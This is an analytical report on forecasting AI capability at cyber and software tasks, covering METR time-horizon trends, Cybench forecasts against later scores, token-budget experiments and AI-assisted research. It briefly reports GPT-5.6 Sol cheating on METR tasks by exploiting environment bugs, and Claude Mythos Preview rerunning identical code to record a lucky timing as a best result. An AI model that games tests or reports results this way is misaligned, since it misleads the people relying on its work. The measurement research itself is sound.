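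The way a tester measures a trend also affects which gains it already includes. AISI fixes the token budget, so a forecaster who wants the date for an uncapped run can add the effect of a larger budget without counting it twice. Lyptus got a more than threefold gain from a larger budget, and a gain of that size would move the date over nine months earlier at a D of 6. The trend in the best published scores already includes much of that gain, because testers have raised budgets over the years.

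### Why the factors are hard to separate

To estimate how far a change in one factor would move the date, a forecaster needs to know how much of past growth came from that factor. Release dates and scores alone do not show this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the contributions of better algorithms and larger scale were hard to separate because developers had introduced both at the same time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) adds that developers may choose how much compute to use based on the quality of their algorithms, which outsiders cannot fully observe. If a company saves its largest training runs for its best methods, compute will look more effective than it is.

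One way to separate the effects of compute and algorithms is to compare models that share a training recipe but differ in compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this for general capability. Whitfill and colleagues did it for time horizons, using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Their estimate implies that doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. They attributed the rest of the historical growth to algorithms, which they estimate made compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. The 95% interval for that yearly factor runs from about 2 to 37, so the split is very uncertain even with this method.

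Data from inside a company could help more. From August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's records on training, compute and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but called that share very uncertain. Readers cannot check this estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

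In the invented example, doubling the pace would cut 24 months to 12, and the range of speed-ups from 1.3 to 3 times would give 18 to 8 months. Applying the whole speed-up to a trend that includes models from after October 2025 would count part of it twice, since those models already reflect some of it.

### Why forecast dates have a long late tail

Uncertainty about the pace of progress makes the average expected date later. Suppose progress is equally likely to run at half the expected pace, at the expected pace, or at one and a half times that pace. The horizon then reaches 48 hours in 48, 24 or 16 months, respectively. Although the pace varies by the same amount in both directions, the slow case is 24 months late and the fast case only 8 months early, so the average is about 29 months rather than 24.

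The time saved by a one-time gain also depends on the pace of progress. The fourfold gain saves 24 months if progress is slow, 12 at the expected pace and 8 if progress is fast. A better agent program therefore moves the expected date most when the models are improving slowly.

The shape of future growth may matter even more. Kwa and colleagues note that a curve that later flattens looks very much like an exponential early on, so past data can't show when a plateau will come. Growth could also speed up, with each doubling taking less time than the last. In its January note, METR gives the example of a forecasting model from the group AI Futures. Changing one setting, which controls how the difficulty of successive doublings changes, can move the model's predicted date for an automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

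### How scoring choices move the date

So far the present horizon has been treated as known, but testers can get very different horizons from the same runs. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent program. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids.

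METR's standard rule is to count such attempts as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gives 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours), but removes all the data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It thought the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

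With a hypothetical doubling time of 6 months, starting a forecast from 71 hours instead of 11.3 hours makes the expected date for a longer target 16 months earlier. Starting from 270 hours makes it more than 27 months earlier. The rule on cheating therefore moves the date more than the fourfold gain in the example does. Security benchmarks need an especially clear rule because the task is to break into a system, and the tester has to specify which systems are part of the task.

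Ordinary choices in the analysis have smaller effects. METR (2026) examined several of these choices in a March note, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human times. The table converts their estimates for software tasks into months, again with D = 6.

| Change in the analysis | Effect on recent horizons | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in METR's curve fitting | 50% horizon up to 20% lower | Up to 2 months later |
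| Using other reasonable curves | 50% horizon up to 35% lower | Up to 4 months later |
| Using other reasonable curves | 80% horizon up to 100% higher | Up to 6 months earlier |
| Leaving out public tasks, for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon 40% lower | 4 months later |
| Correcting for noise in human times | 50% horizon perhaps 30% lower | 3 months later |
| Taking failed human attempts into account | 28–47% higher | 2 to 3 months earlier |

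The choice of tasks matters more than most of these factors. It often changes the result by a factor of two in either direction, which moves the expected date by 6 months. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The best models are more likely to fail these tasks, but the human times for them are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In its March note, METR found that 80% of its earlier estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A fourfold error is two doublings, which would move the expected date by 12 months.

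If the estimates of how long tasks take humans are all wrong by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. The expected date doesn't change either when the target is a particular task, because the present horizon and the task's estimated length are both wrong by that factor. The date moves only when the target is a fixed number of hours.

Doubling times are more reliable than horizons, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all models' horizons in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Over eight doublings, that interval alone puts the expected date anywhere from 3.6 to 5.3 years away. When they randomly varied their data 10,000 times, the forecast date for a one-month horizon had an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval excludes future changes in the trend and differences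 between test tasks and real work, which they considered the larger uncertainties.

Some errors in the estimated human times change the measured doubling time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the team's own tasks. They suspected the difference came from SWE-bench's time estimates, which assumed an engineer who already knew the code. Four problems listed as taking under 15 minutes took METR's testers 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the times for easy tasks makes earlier, weaker models look less capable than they were, so later progress looks faster. Eight doublings would take about a year and a half at 70 days each, and just over three years at 143 days each.

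## Training compute and general capability as predictors of cyber scores

Forecasters can predict a future model's cyber score from its training compute, because developers plan their largest training runs well in advance, or from the date alone, if the best models improve at a steady rate. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, compared the two approaches in February 2025. They then forecast scores on Cybench, the set of 40 CTFs from human competitions. Models have since reached those scores, so anyone can now check the forecast.

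### Six routes from compute or date to a score

The two simplest routes go straight from an input x, either training compute or release date, to a benchmark score y along an S-shaped curve:

$$y = \sigma(ax + b)$$

The other four first predict a measure of general capability, z, with a straight line, and then predict the score from z:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Pimpale and colleagues tried two such measures. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. As in chess, a model gains points by winning, and gains more for beating a strong opponent. The other measure, PC-1, is the first principal component of a table of benchmark results, which is the single weighted average of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Earlier research found that it accounts for about 80%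 of that variation.

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations in the first large training run on text, measured on a logarithmic scale. Developers often train a small model on more text than is efficient because a small model is cheaper to run. To make models comparable, the researchers converted each one's compute to the smallest amount that could have produced equally good text prediction. They did not count later training or the compute a model uses while working on a task.

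The straight line was fitted only to frontier models, meaning models that no earlier model had beaten (or, when compute is the predictor, no model with less compute). The S-curve in the second step was fitted to all models, on the assumption that general capability translates into scores the same way for weak and strong models.

Substituting the line into the curve gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which is also an S-curve in x. The two-step route therefore produces the same shape of forecast as a direct one. Any advantage would come from using more data to estimate the same two numbers, the slope ec and the intercept ed + f.

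The researchers tested all six routes on 38 past open-weight models to see which worked best. The models had scores on six general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, science questions and following instructions. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each route to the first group and used it to predict the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, where 0.10 means forecasts typically missed by about ten percentage points.

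| Route | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date gave the smallest errors, but only when it was used to predict a measure of general capability, which was then used to predict the benchmark score. When each was used to predict scores directly, compute did slightly better. Compute also did better in a separate test that included all models, not just frontier ones, with an error of 0.102 against 0.146 for release date. This is unsurprising because developers release weak models every month, so a model's release date is a poor guide to its capability. For the best model available at a given time, release date reflects both growth in compute and better training methods, while compute doesn't account for the better methods.

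The ranking is uncertain. Some of the test periods were only two months long and included few frontier models, so the difference between 0.082 and 0.105 could be due to chance. None of the six benchmarks involved security or required a model to act over many steps. The backtest is therefore much stronger evidence for the general method than for any forecast about hacking.

### The forecast for Cybench

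For Cybench, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, a method that came second in the backtest. Missing data largely ruled out the alternatives. Most leading developers no longer disclose training compute, and many leading models lack the benchmark scores needed for PC-1, whereas nearly all have an Elo rating.

A low-elicitation forecast, meant for models that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark, used results from 17 models. Each model ran in a simple agent program with two command shells and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. A high-elicitation forecast also used the best publicly reported scores, which other testers had obtained with other agent programs.

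| | January 2026 | Date of 90% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low elicitation | 55% | June 2027 | |
| High elicitation | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |

These figures are based on only 13 models that had both an Elo rating and a Cybench score from the simple agent program. The best of them, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 8 of the 40 tasks, so the researchers were extrapolating to 90% from scores of 20% or lower. One extra task changes a model's score by 2.5 points, which can noticeably change the fitted slope.

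Elo ratings also predict skill at such tasks only loosely. GPT-4o and the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost identical ratings, 1285 and 1284, but Claude solved 20% of Cybench and GPT-4o solved 12.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Claude scored 33% and GPT-4o scored 21%. The ratings come from people choosing between two chat answers, which doesn't test whether a model can work through a long technical task by itself.

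### When models reached 90%

In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document describing how it tested the model, Anthropic reports an average success rate of 82% on Cybench. The best known score at the start of 2026 was therefore 16 points above the high-elicitation forecast and 27 points above the low-elicitation one.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Anthropic reports that it averaged 93% and describes the benchmark as saturated. Anthropic also reports a 90% average for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model from the same month. By these figures, models reached 90% ten months before the high-elicitation date, sixteen months before the low-elicitation date, and two months before the earliest date in the 95% interval. If another company's model reached 90% sooner, the error is larger.

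However, Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on only 37 of the 40 tasks, citing infrastructure and timing problems. The model's 93% average on those 37 equals about 34.4 solved tasks, or 86% of the full 40 if the other three count as failures. To reach 90% overall, it would need to average at least 53% on the missing tasks. That seems likely for a model at this level, unless the three were unusually hard.

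Counting tasks solved at least once avoids the problem. Opus 4.6 solved all 37 at least once in 30 attempts, which is 92.5% of the full 40 even if it could never solve the other three. On this looser standard, models had reached 90% by February 2026, possibly earlier.

The choice of tasks and set-up can also move scores by more than the difference between two model generations. Anthropic first reported that Opus 4.5 scored 82% on 39 tasks, then three months later reported 79% on 37. By April 2026 it was using only 35 of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, on which Opus 4.5 scored 89% and Opus 4.6 scored 100%. Dropping two tasks cannot explain Opus 4.5's rise from 79% to 89%, because the model solved about 29 of the 37 tasks and about 31 of the 35. Anthropic must have changed which tasks it ran or how it ran them. Under the April conditions, Opus 4.5 would have come within a point of the threshold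 in November 2025.

If every omitted task counts as a failure, no model can now reach 90% on Cybench, because only 35 of its 40 tasks are in use and the highest possible average is 87.5%. A forecast question about Cybench needed a rule for missing tasks before the benchmark saturated, when testers still had a reason to run the whole set.

### Where the forecast went wrong

The timing of the error gives a clue to its cause. Because the two steps combine into one S-curve, the logit of the forecast score rises in a straight line over time. The high-elicitation figures, 66% in January 2026 and 90% in December 2026, imply a rise of about 0.14 logits a month. From that rate one can work out roughly when each later score was due. (The dates are approximate, since the researchers obtained the 90% date by resampling their data and the 66% from a single fit.)

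| Model | Released | Score | Due according to the forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 38% | April 2025 | 1 month late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 60% | November 2025 | 1–2 months early |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 82% | July 2026 | 7–8 months early |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93% | February 2027 | 12 months early |

The score for Opus 4 comes from TakeOverBench, a website that collects results on dangerous capabilities, and the others come from Anthropic. TakeOverBench also lists 38% for Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and 55% for Sonnet 4.5, which would almost exactly match the forecast. The forecast was therefore close up to September 2025, and nearly all of the error built up over the next five months.

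Irregular describes a similar pattern over a longer period. Most models scored below 25% through late 2024, and scores rose most steeply in the second half of 2025.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that progress might be faster than even their high-elicitation forecast, because nearly all the models in their data dated from a period when progress came mainly from larger initial training runs. Reasoning models had only just appeared, and the forecasting method did not account for the extra compute they use while answering.

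The warning was right about the direction, but the timing fits only partly, because reasoning models had been available for almost a year when Opus 4.1 still scored 38%. The explanation still works if developers needed a year to train models that reason effectively while using tools, or if testers let the later models use far more tokens. Running Opus 4.6 in the original agent program, with its 50-message limit, would help show how much of the gain depends on longer runs.

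Weak elicitation could also explain some of the forecast error. Pimpale and colleagues suggested that their two Cybench forecasts were close together because few people had yet tried hard to raise scores on that benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple program and 62.2% in the best public one, a gap of 1.2 logits. Adding the same gap to the low-elicitation forecast for Cybench gives 80% in January 2026, when the actual score was 82%. It also moves the forecast date for reaching 90% to about July 2026, which removes roughly half of the ten-month error.

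The close match is probably a coincidence. Anthropic ran Cybench with a fairly plain set-up of a code editor, a terminal and standard security tools, and its 82% is an average over single attempts. The top programs on the SWE-bench leaderboard used much more elaborate methods, with prompts written for that benchmark and extra compute. Some of the apparent elicitation gap must therefore be due to improvement in the models.

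Memorised solutions could also have raised the later scores, because Cybench tasks come from public competitions and the answers may have been in newer models' training data. Irregular notes that some published scores for older models had already been adjusted downwards for this reason. Contamination is unlikely to be the main cause, though, since Irregular saw a similar late-2025 jump on private tasks that it designed to avoid overlap with public ones. It attributes that jump to better reasoning, better-chosen training data and changes in the agent programs.

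Better-chosen training data would make this kind of forecast in particular less accurate, because the method assumes that general ratings and security scores keep the same relation across model generations. If developers start training specifically for long programming or security tasks, scores on those tasks can rise while chat users see little difference. Determining how much of cyber skill comes from such training requires experiments on the training itself.

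### What people forecast

Human forecasters underestimated progress by about as much as the statistical model did. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 respondents, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, on the best scores that models would reach on several benchmarks by the end of 2025. The median forecast for Cybench was 62% and the actual score was 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. At 0.14 logits a month, that gap equals about seven months of progress.

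Mantic's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025*, a copy of a prediction-market version of the question, allowed any AI system with any tools or agent program, as long as it worked within realistic limits and had no unfair advantage over the human competitors. The question specified the original 40 tasks, but the 82% score is from a run on 39. Counting the missing task as a failure gives 80%, which is still well above the forecast.

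The same forecasters did much better on the other benchmarks. Epoch AI judges that the median forecasts were basically right for research engineering and very hard mathematics, where respondents predicted 40% and the best model got 40.7%. The forecasts were fairly close for programming and ordinary computer use. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also concludes that the combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks, though too low on AI companies' revenue. The forecasters had a reasonable idea of how fast AI would improve overall and were surprised mostly by security, which is further evidence that general capability became a worse guide to cyber scores during 2025.

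Early in 2025, three forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, predicted a year-end score of 62.3%. The latest estimate for Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025* is 82.6%, from nine forecasters. The later figure is almost exactly right, but forecasters can revise their answers as new scores appear, so it is little evidence of foresight. The early forecasts were close to one another (62% in the survey, 62.3% on Metaculus and 66% from the statistical method), but this is not strong confirmation, since all three groups had access to the same small set of published results.

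Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) came closest. Using a logistic curve, he projected Cybench scores of 40% for December 2024, 80% for December 2025 and 100% for December 2026. Dean, one of the survey's organisers, wrote the forecast in April 2025 as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast.

Dean's conditions differed from everyone else's. His scores refer to the best model inside the leading American company, which may be ahead of anything on sale. The model gets ten attempts at each task and is told whether each answer is right, but it must not cost more than a human would to do the same work. Opus 4.5 averaged 82% on single attempts without either advantage. Under Dean's rules, the best internal model would probably have scored higher unless the cost limit held it back, so his 80% was likely somewhat too low.

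His predicted date for a 100% score was also about ten months too late. Opus 4.6 solved every task it was given in February 2026, although it had 30 attempts instead of 10 and three tasks were left out. His forecast assumed unusually fast progress, but actual results overtook it within a year.

| Forecast | Made | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, high elicitation | February 2025 | 66% in January 2026 | 82% |
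| Pimpale and colleagues, high elicitation | February 2025 | 90% in December 2026 | February 2026 |
| Survey median | Winter 2024–25 | 62% at the end of 2025 | 82% |
| Dean | April 2025 | 80% in December 2025 | 82%, under stricter rules on attempts |
| Dean | April 2025 | 100% in December 2026 | February 2026, on 37 tasks and with 30 attempts |

### What slower growth in training compute would do

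All of these forecasts assume that developers keep increasing the inputs to AI roughly as they have in the past. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that the compute in large initial training runs doubles about every nine months, which is sixteenfold growth in three years. Part of the increase comes from faster chips. The rest comes from using more chips and training for longer, so a shortage of chips, electricity or money could slow the growth. Money may run short first, if OpenAI's spending projections are a guide.

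Whitfill and colleagues estimate that each doubling of training compute lengthens the software time horizon by about 37%, or 0.45 of a doubling. If compute doubles every nine months, it adds about 0.05 horizon doublings a month. A cyber horizon that doubles every five months gains 0.2 doublings a month, so if the software estimate also applied to cyber, compute would directly account for roughly a quarter of that growth.

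For a target four doublings away, the date would move as follows.

| Growth in training compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Months to target |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at the past rate | 5 months | 20 |
| Halves | 5.7 months | 23 |
| Stops | 6.7 months | 27 |
| Halves, and algorithmic progress slows in proportion | 10 months | 40 |

The first three rows assume that algorithmic progress does not depend on compute. The last row follows Whitfill and colleagues in assuming that it does. The same slowdown causes a delay of 3 months under the first assumption and 20 months under the second.

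The right answer may fall outside that range. The calculation combines a 2022 growth rate with an effect measured on open models from 2024, and it applies a result about programming to hacking. It also covers only the initial training run, though spending on later training has grown too. A company short of money or chips could cut one kind of training to protect the other.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. Predictions based on training compute would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order, whereas predictions based on release date would at least have ranked them correctly. A single model trained with less compute than its predecessor isn't evidence that progress is about to slow, because the developer may have found a better use for its resources.

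The date a threshold is reached does not always depend on a company's strongest model. Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic does not count as a frontier model, reached an average of 90% on Cybench in the same month as Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had delayed Opus 4.6 by a few months, the date for reaching 90% would have been the same.

### AI-assisted research

If AI systems help to build their successors, the doubling time could shorten. Dean's scenario illustrates how strong this effect could become in theory. After Cybench is saturated, he extrapolates from an assumed multiplier for the speed of AI research. He measures hacking skill as a 50% horizon, in the working time of a top five-person team.

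| Date | Assumed speed of research | Hacking horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.05 | 10 minutes | |
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 50 minutes | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | 2 | 5 hours | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | 5 | 24 hours | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 400 hours | 1 month |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200,000 hours | about two weeks |

Through the end of 2026, the implied doubling times are close to those researchers have fitted to cyber tasks. The dramatic changes all come later and result from the multiplier. Dean's good result for December 2025 therefore provides very little evidence about the rest of his table.

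Anthropic has tried to measure the multiplier by asking its own staff. In late 2025, 18 employees, mostly heavy users of its coding tool, tested Opus 4.5, and Anthropic reports a median estimate that the model doubled their productivity. The median was the same for Opus 4.6, from a broader group of 16 respondents. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic reports an average of roughly four times the productivity of working without AI.

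These are impressions and can be unreliable. In the Opus 4.6 survey, five of the 16 respondents initially answered that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or could within three months given better software around it. Anthropic contacted all five because some of their other answers were inconsistent with this one. Each had either used a different or easier standard or became more pessimistic on reflection.

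More output per researcher does not mean equally faster progress, because researchers need compute to try promising ideas at a large scale, and each further improvement tends to be harder to find. Anthropic estimated that the fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview less than doubled the pace of progress.

Suppose compute stays the same and the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power α. Quadrupling output then multiplies the pace by 4^α, which is less than 2 whenever α is less than 0.5. With an invented value of α = 0.3, the pace rises by half, and a target 20 months away takes about 13 months to reach. But if output had already doubled while the models behind the trend were in development, the trend reflects that doubling, and only the second one adds to the pace. The pace then rises by 23% and the target takes about 16 months, so a forecaster who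 ignores the first doubling would move the date forward by 7 months instead of 4.

Anthropic also examined whether its models were improving faster than before. It used the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to combine results from around 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into a single capability score for each model. Its best models' scores rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after a chosen date as before it, depending on which of three dates it used. Much of this result depends on Mythos Preview, whose score is uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it well.

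A steeper slope does not show that AI caused it. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the models available at the time. The company calls this its most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. METR's study of Anthropic's records tentatively attributed most of the company's speed-up to AI assistance, but it covers a later period, so both findings may be correct.

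Anthropic's examples of failures by Mythos Preview suggest why large gains on individual tasks had not yet made research dramatically faster. In one case, a user asked the model to speed up some code. After it had finished improving the code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, and recorded an unusually fast run as a new best result. In its notes, it described the repeats as a search for lucky measurements. Staff also reported that the model was weak at judging what matters, checking results and managing a week of loosely defined work. A researcher who has to look for such mistakes loses some of the time the model saves.

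Such measurements always lag behind the models. The slope up to Mythos Preview can reflect only help from earlier models, and any speedup in research from Mythos Preview itself would first appear in its successors' scores.

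## Experiments that vary the token budget

Testers can give a model more compute for each attempt at a task without training it further. AISI, Irregular and Lyptus have measured the effect by testing the same models with several token budgets. Larger budgets raised the scores every time, and on security tasks the gain equals months of ordinary progress. It is less clear whether larger budgets also make progress faster.

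### How a longer attempt helps

A larger budget gives the model more turns to test a guess, read the result and try again, so it can recover from a mistake or abandon a bad approach for another.

A long attempt can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so some experiments replace earlier turns with a summary. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues had the model write a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. This lets the attempt continue almost indefinitely, though the model may lose a detail it needs later. AISI's long runs on security tasks used the same kind of summary.

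A token budget covers both the text a model reads and the text it writes, and the model rereads the accumulated text on every turn. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 turns on a programming benchmark use up to 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn, presumably nearly all for rereading. At that rate, 50 million tokens would last about 780 turns.

Extra turns help more when the model can tell whether a guess worked. In security tasks it usually can, because a failed break-in is obvious and a program checks the flag at once. The same researchers tested such feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The chance to answer again raised models' scores by 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points without it. On HealthBench, where the model gives medical advice and a grader compares it with doctors' criteria, raising the budget from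 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

### The AISI and Irregular study

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes a joint study with Irregular. Each organisation used some of its private security tasks to test models released before November 2025 and models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

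Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. When the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, they solved about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Older models also benefited, but less.

In AISI's data, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

$$p(B) \approx p(B_0) + g\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{B}{B_0}\right)$$

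Here B is the token budget, B₀ is a smaller starting budget, and g is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. This is about 4.6 doublings, so g is a little over 5 points. The next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5 after that another 100 million. The pattern has to end before 100%, but the formula doesn't specify where.

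AISI acknowledges it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. It also cannot separate the effect of the agent program from that of the model, although newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of program.

### The cost of a success

AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. At AISI's average, a full test of one model, with five attempts at each of 71 tasks, would cost about $3,550.

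Irregular proposes a different measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is very small, because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to attempts that would fail anyway. AISI reports this U-shaped curve in both organisations' data on difficult tasks.

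Equal gains per doubling are enough to produce such a curve. Suppose a model never succeeds with 2.5 million tokens, each doubling adds 10 points and, for simplicity, every attempt uses its whole budget.

| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 10% | 50 million |
| 10 million | 20% | 50 million |
| 20 million | 30% | 67 million |
| 40 million | 40% | 100 million |

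In this example, the cost per success is lowest with a budget of about 7 million tokens per attempt, which is 2.7 times the budget at which successes begin. In practice, an attempt ends when it succeeds, which raises this figure only slightly. An attacker who can retry freely would therefore use fairly short attempts, even though long ones succeed more often. A threshold for cost per success and a threshold for success rate can be reached at very different dates, and a larger budget mainly helps reach the success-rate threshold.

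### Ten models on the same CTFs

McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's results from 71 CTF tasks and a cyber range called The Last Ones. The CTF results cover ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The range results cover five models, with up to 100 million tokens.

For each successful attempt, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded. They could calculate the success rate at any smaller budget by counting any success that took more tokens as a failure. Because this method uses the same attempts for every budget, a higher score at a larger budget cannot come from a luckier set of attempts. The method assumes that models would work the same way under a tighter limit.

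All ten curves for the CTFs were still rising at 50 million tokens, but the test for "still rising" was lenient. A curve passed if its slope over the last doubling, from 25 to 50 million tokens, was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. With 355 attempts per model, two additional successes in that range are enough to pass. The result is good evidence that 50 million tokens is not a hard ceiling, but not that a much larger budget would add much. However, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the latest models scored higher still on its narrow tasks with more than 100 million tokens.

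On The Last Ones, three of the five curves were still rising at the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve had levelled off, apparently because the model could not complete the remaining steps, and Claude Mythos Preview's had levelled off at a high score.

An earlier AISI study of cyber ranges compared the effect of larger token budgets with that of better models. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If that rise was exponential, a 59% improvement equals about five months of progress. If it was linear and the 59% applied to Opus 4.6, it equals about 13 months. Results above 10 million tokens are less certain, because AISI had only five runs beyond that point for several models.

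### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older models could not, needs fewer tokens, or succeeds more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues measured each of these separately on the CTFs and five other benchmarks.

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its five attempts, which excludes a single lucky success. It rose strongly on the CTFs, especially among hard tasks. Only the mathematics benchmark showed a larger effect.
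- Efficiency is the number of tokens the model writes to solve a task within its reach. Newer models wrote fewer, and the saving was larger on the CTFs than on any other benchmark.
- Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on tasks within the model's reach. It also rose on the CTFs, again mostly on hard tasks.

The researchers conclude that progress across all the benchmarks came mainly from reach and reliability. Security fits that conclusion least well because its efficiency gains were so large. Those gains were similar on the tasks that every model could solve, so they don't simply reflect a change in which tasks were counted.

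If a new model needs half as many tokens as its predecessor for the same work, it can do as much with a cap of 2.5 million tokens as its predecessor could with 5 million. AISI's trend under the 2.5 million cap therefore already includes part of the effect of a larger budget, but not any improvement in what models can solve that appears only after 10 or 20 million tokens.

Although newer models did better on average, AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. If a threshold concerns one particular range or target, models may well reach it later than the general trend suggests.

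### Software tasks where extra tokens added little

Larger budgets helped much less on two software benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks in a command-line terminal, raising it from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points.

These comparisons start from budgets that were already large. The TerminalBench budget rose from 7.3 to 10 million tokens, less than half a doubling, so the score still gained almost 3 points per doubling, which is not negligible. When AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on the software tasks improved by about 25%. SWE-Bench Pro is the better counterexample, since its budget nearly doubled and its score barely changed.

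The difference is probably due to how failed attempts ended. On SWE-Bench Pro, 99% of failures ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, even after feedback that it was wrong. Only 1% ran out of tokens, compared with 39% on TerminalBench. More tokens can help an attempt that was still making progress, but not one that keeps repeating a wrong answer.

The study left the security tasks out of this comparison. A tester could easily estimate the likely gain from a larger budget by counting the failed attempts on a benchmark in which the model was still trying new approaches when it reached the token cap.

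### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared the tokens a task requires with the time it takes a skilled human. It used 78 of its own CTF tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks and recorded the fewest tokens that any model had needed for each. The relation is roughly a power law:

$$\text{tokens} = c\,t^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

Here t is the human time and c is a constant. A task that takes a human twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a low time horizon may partly reflect the token cap. No model AISI tested could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens on The Last Ones, which takes an expert an estimated 20 hours.

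AISI illustrates the relation with a one-minute task that takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task that takes millions and a week-long task that takes billions. These figures don't fit the exponent. With α at 1 or below, an hour-long task should take at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but AISI's figures imply about a thousand times as many. Starting from 30 million tokens for a 20-hour task, the power law gives only 50 to 60 million for a 40-hour week, rather than billions.

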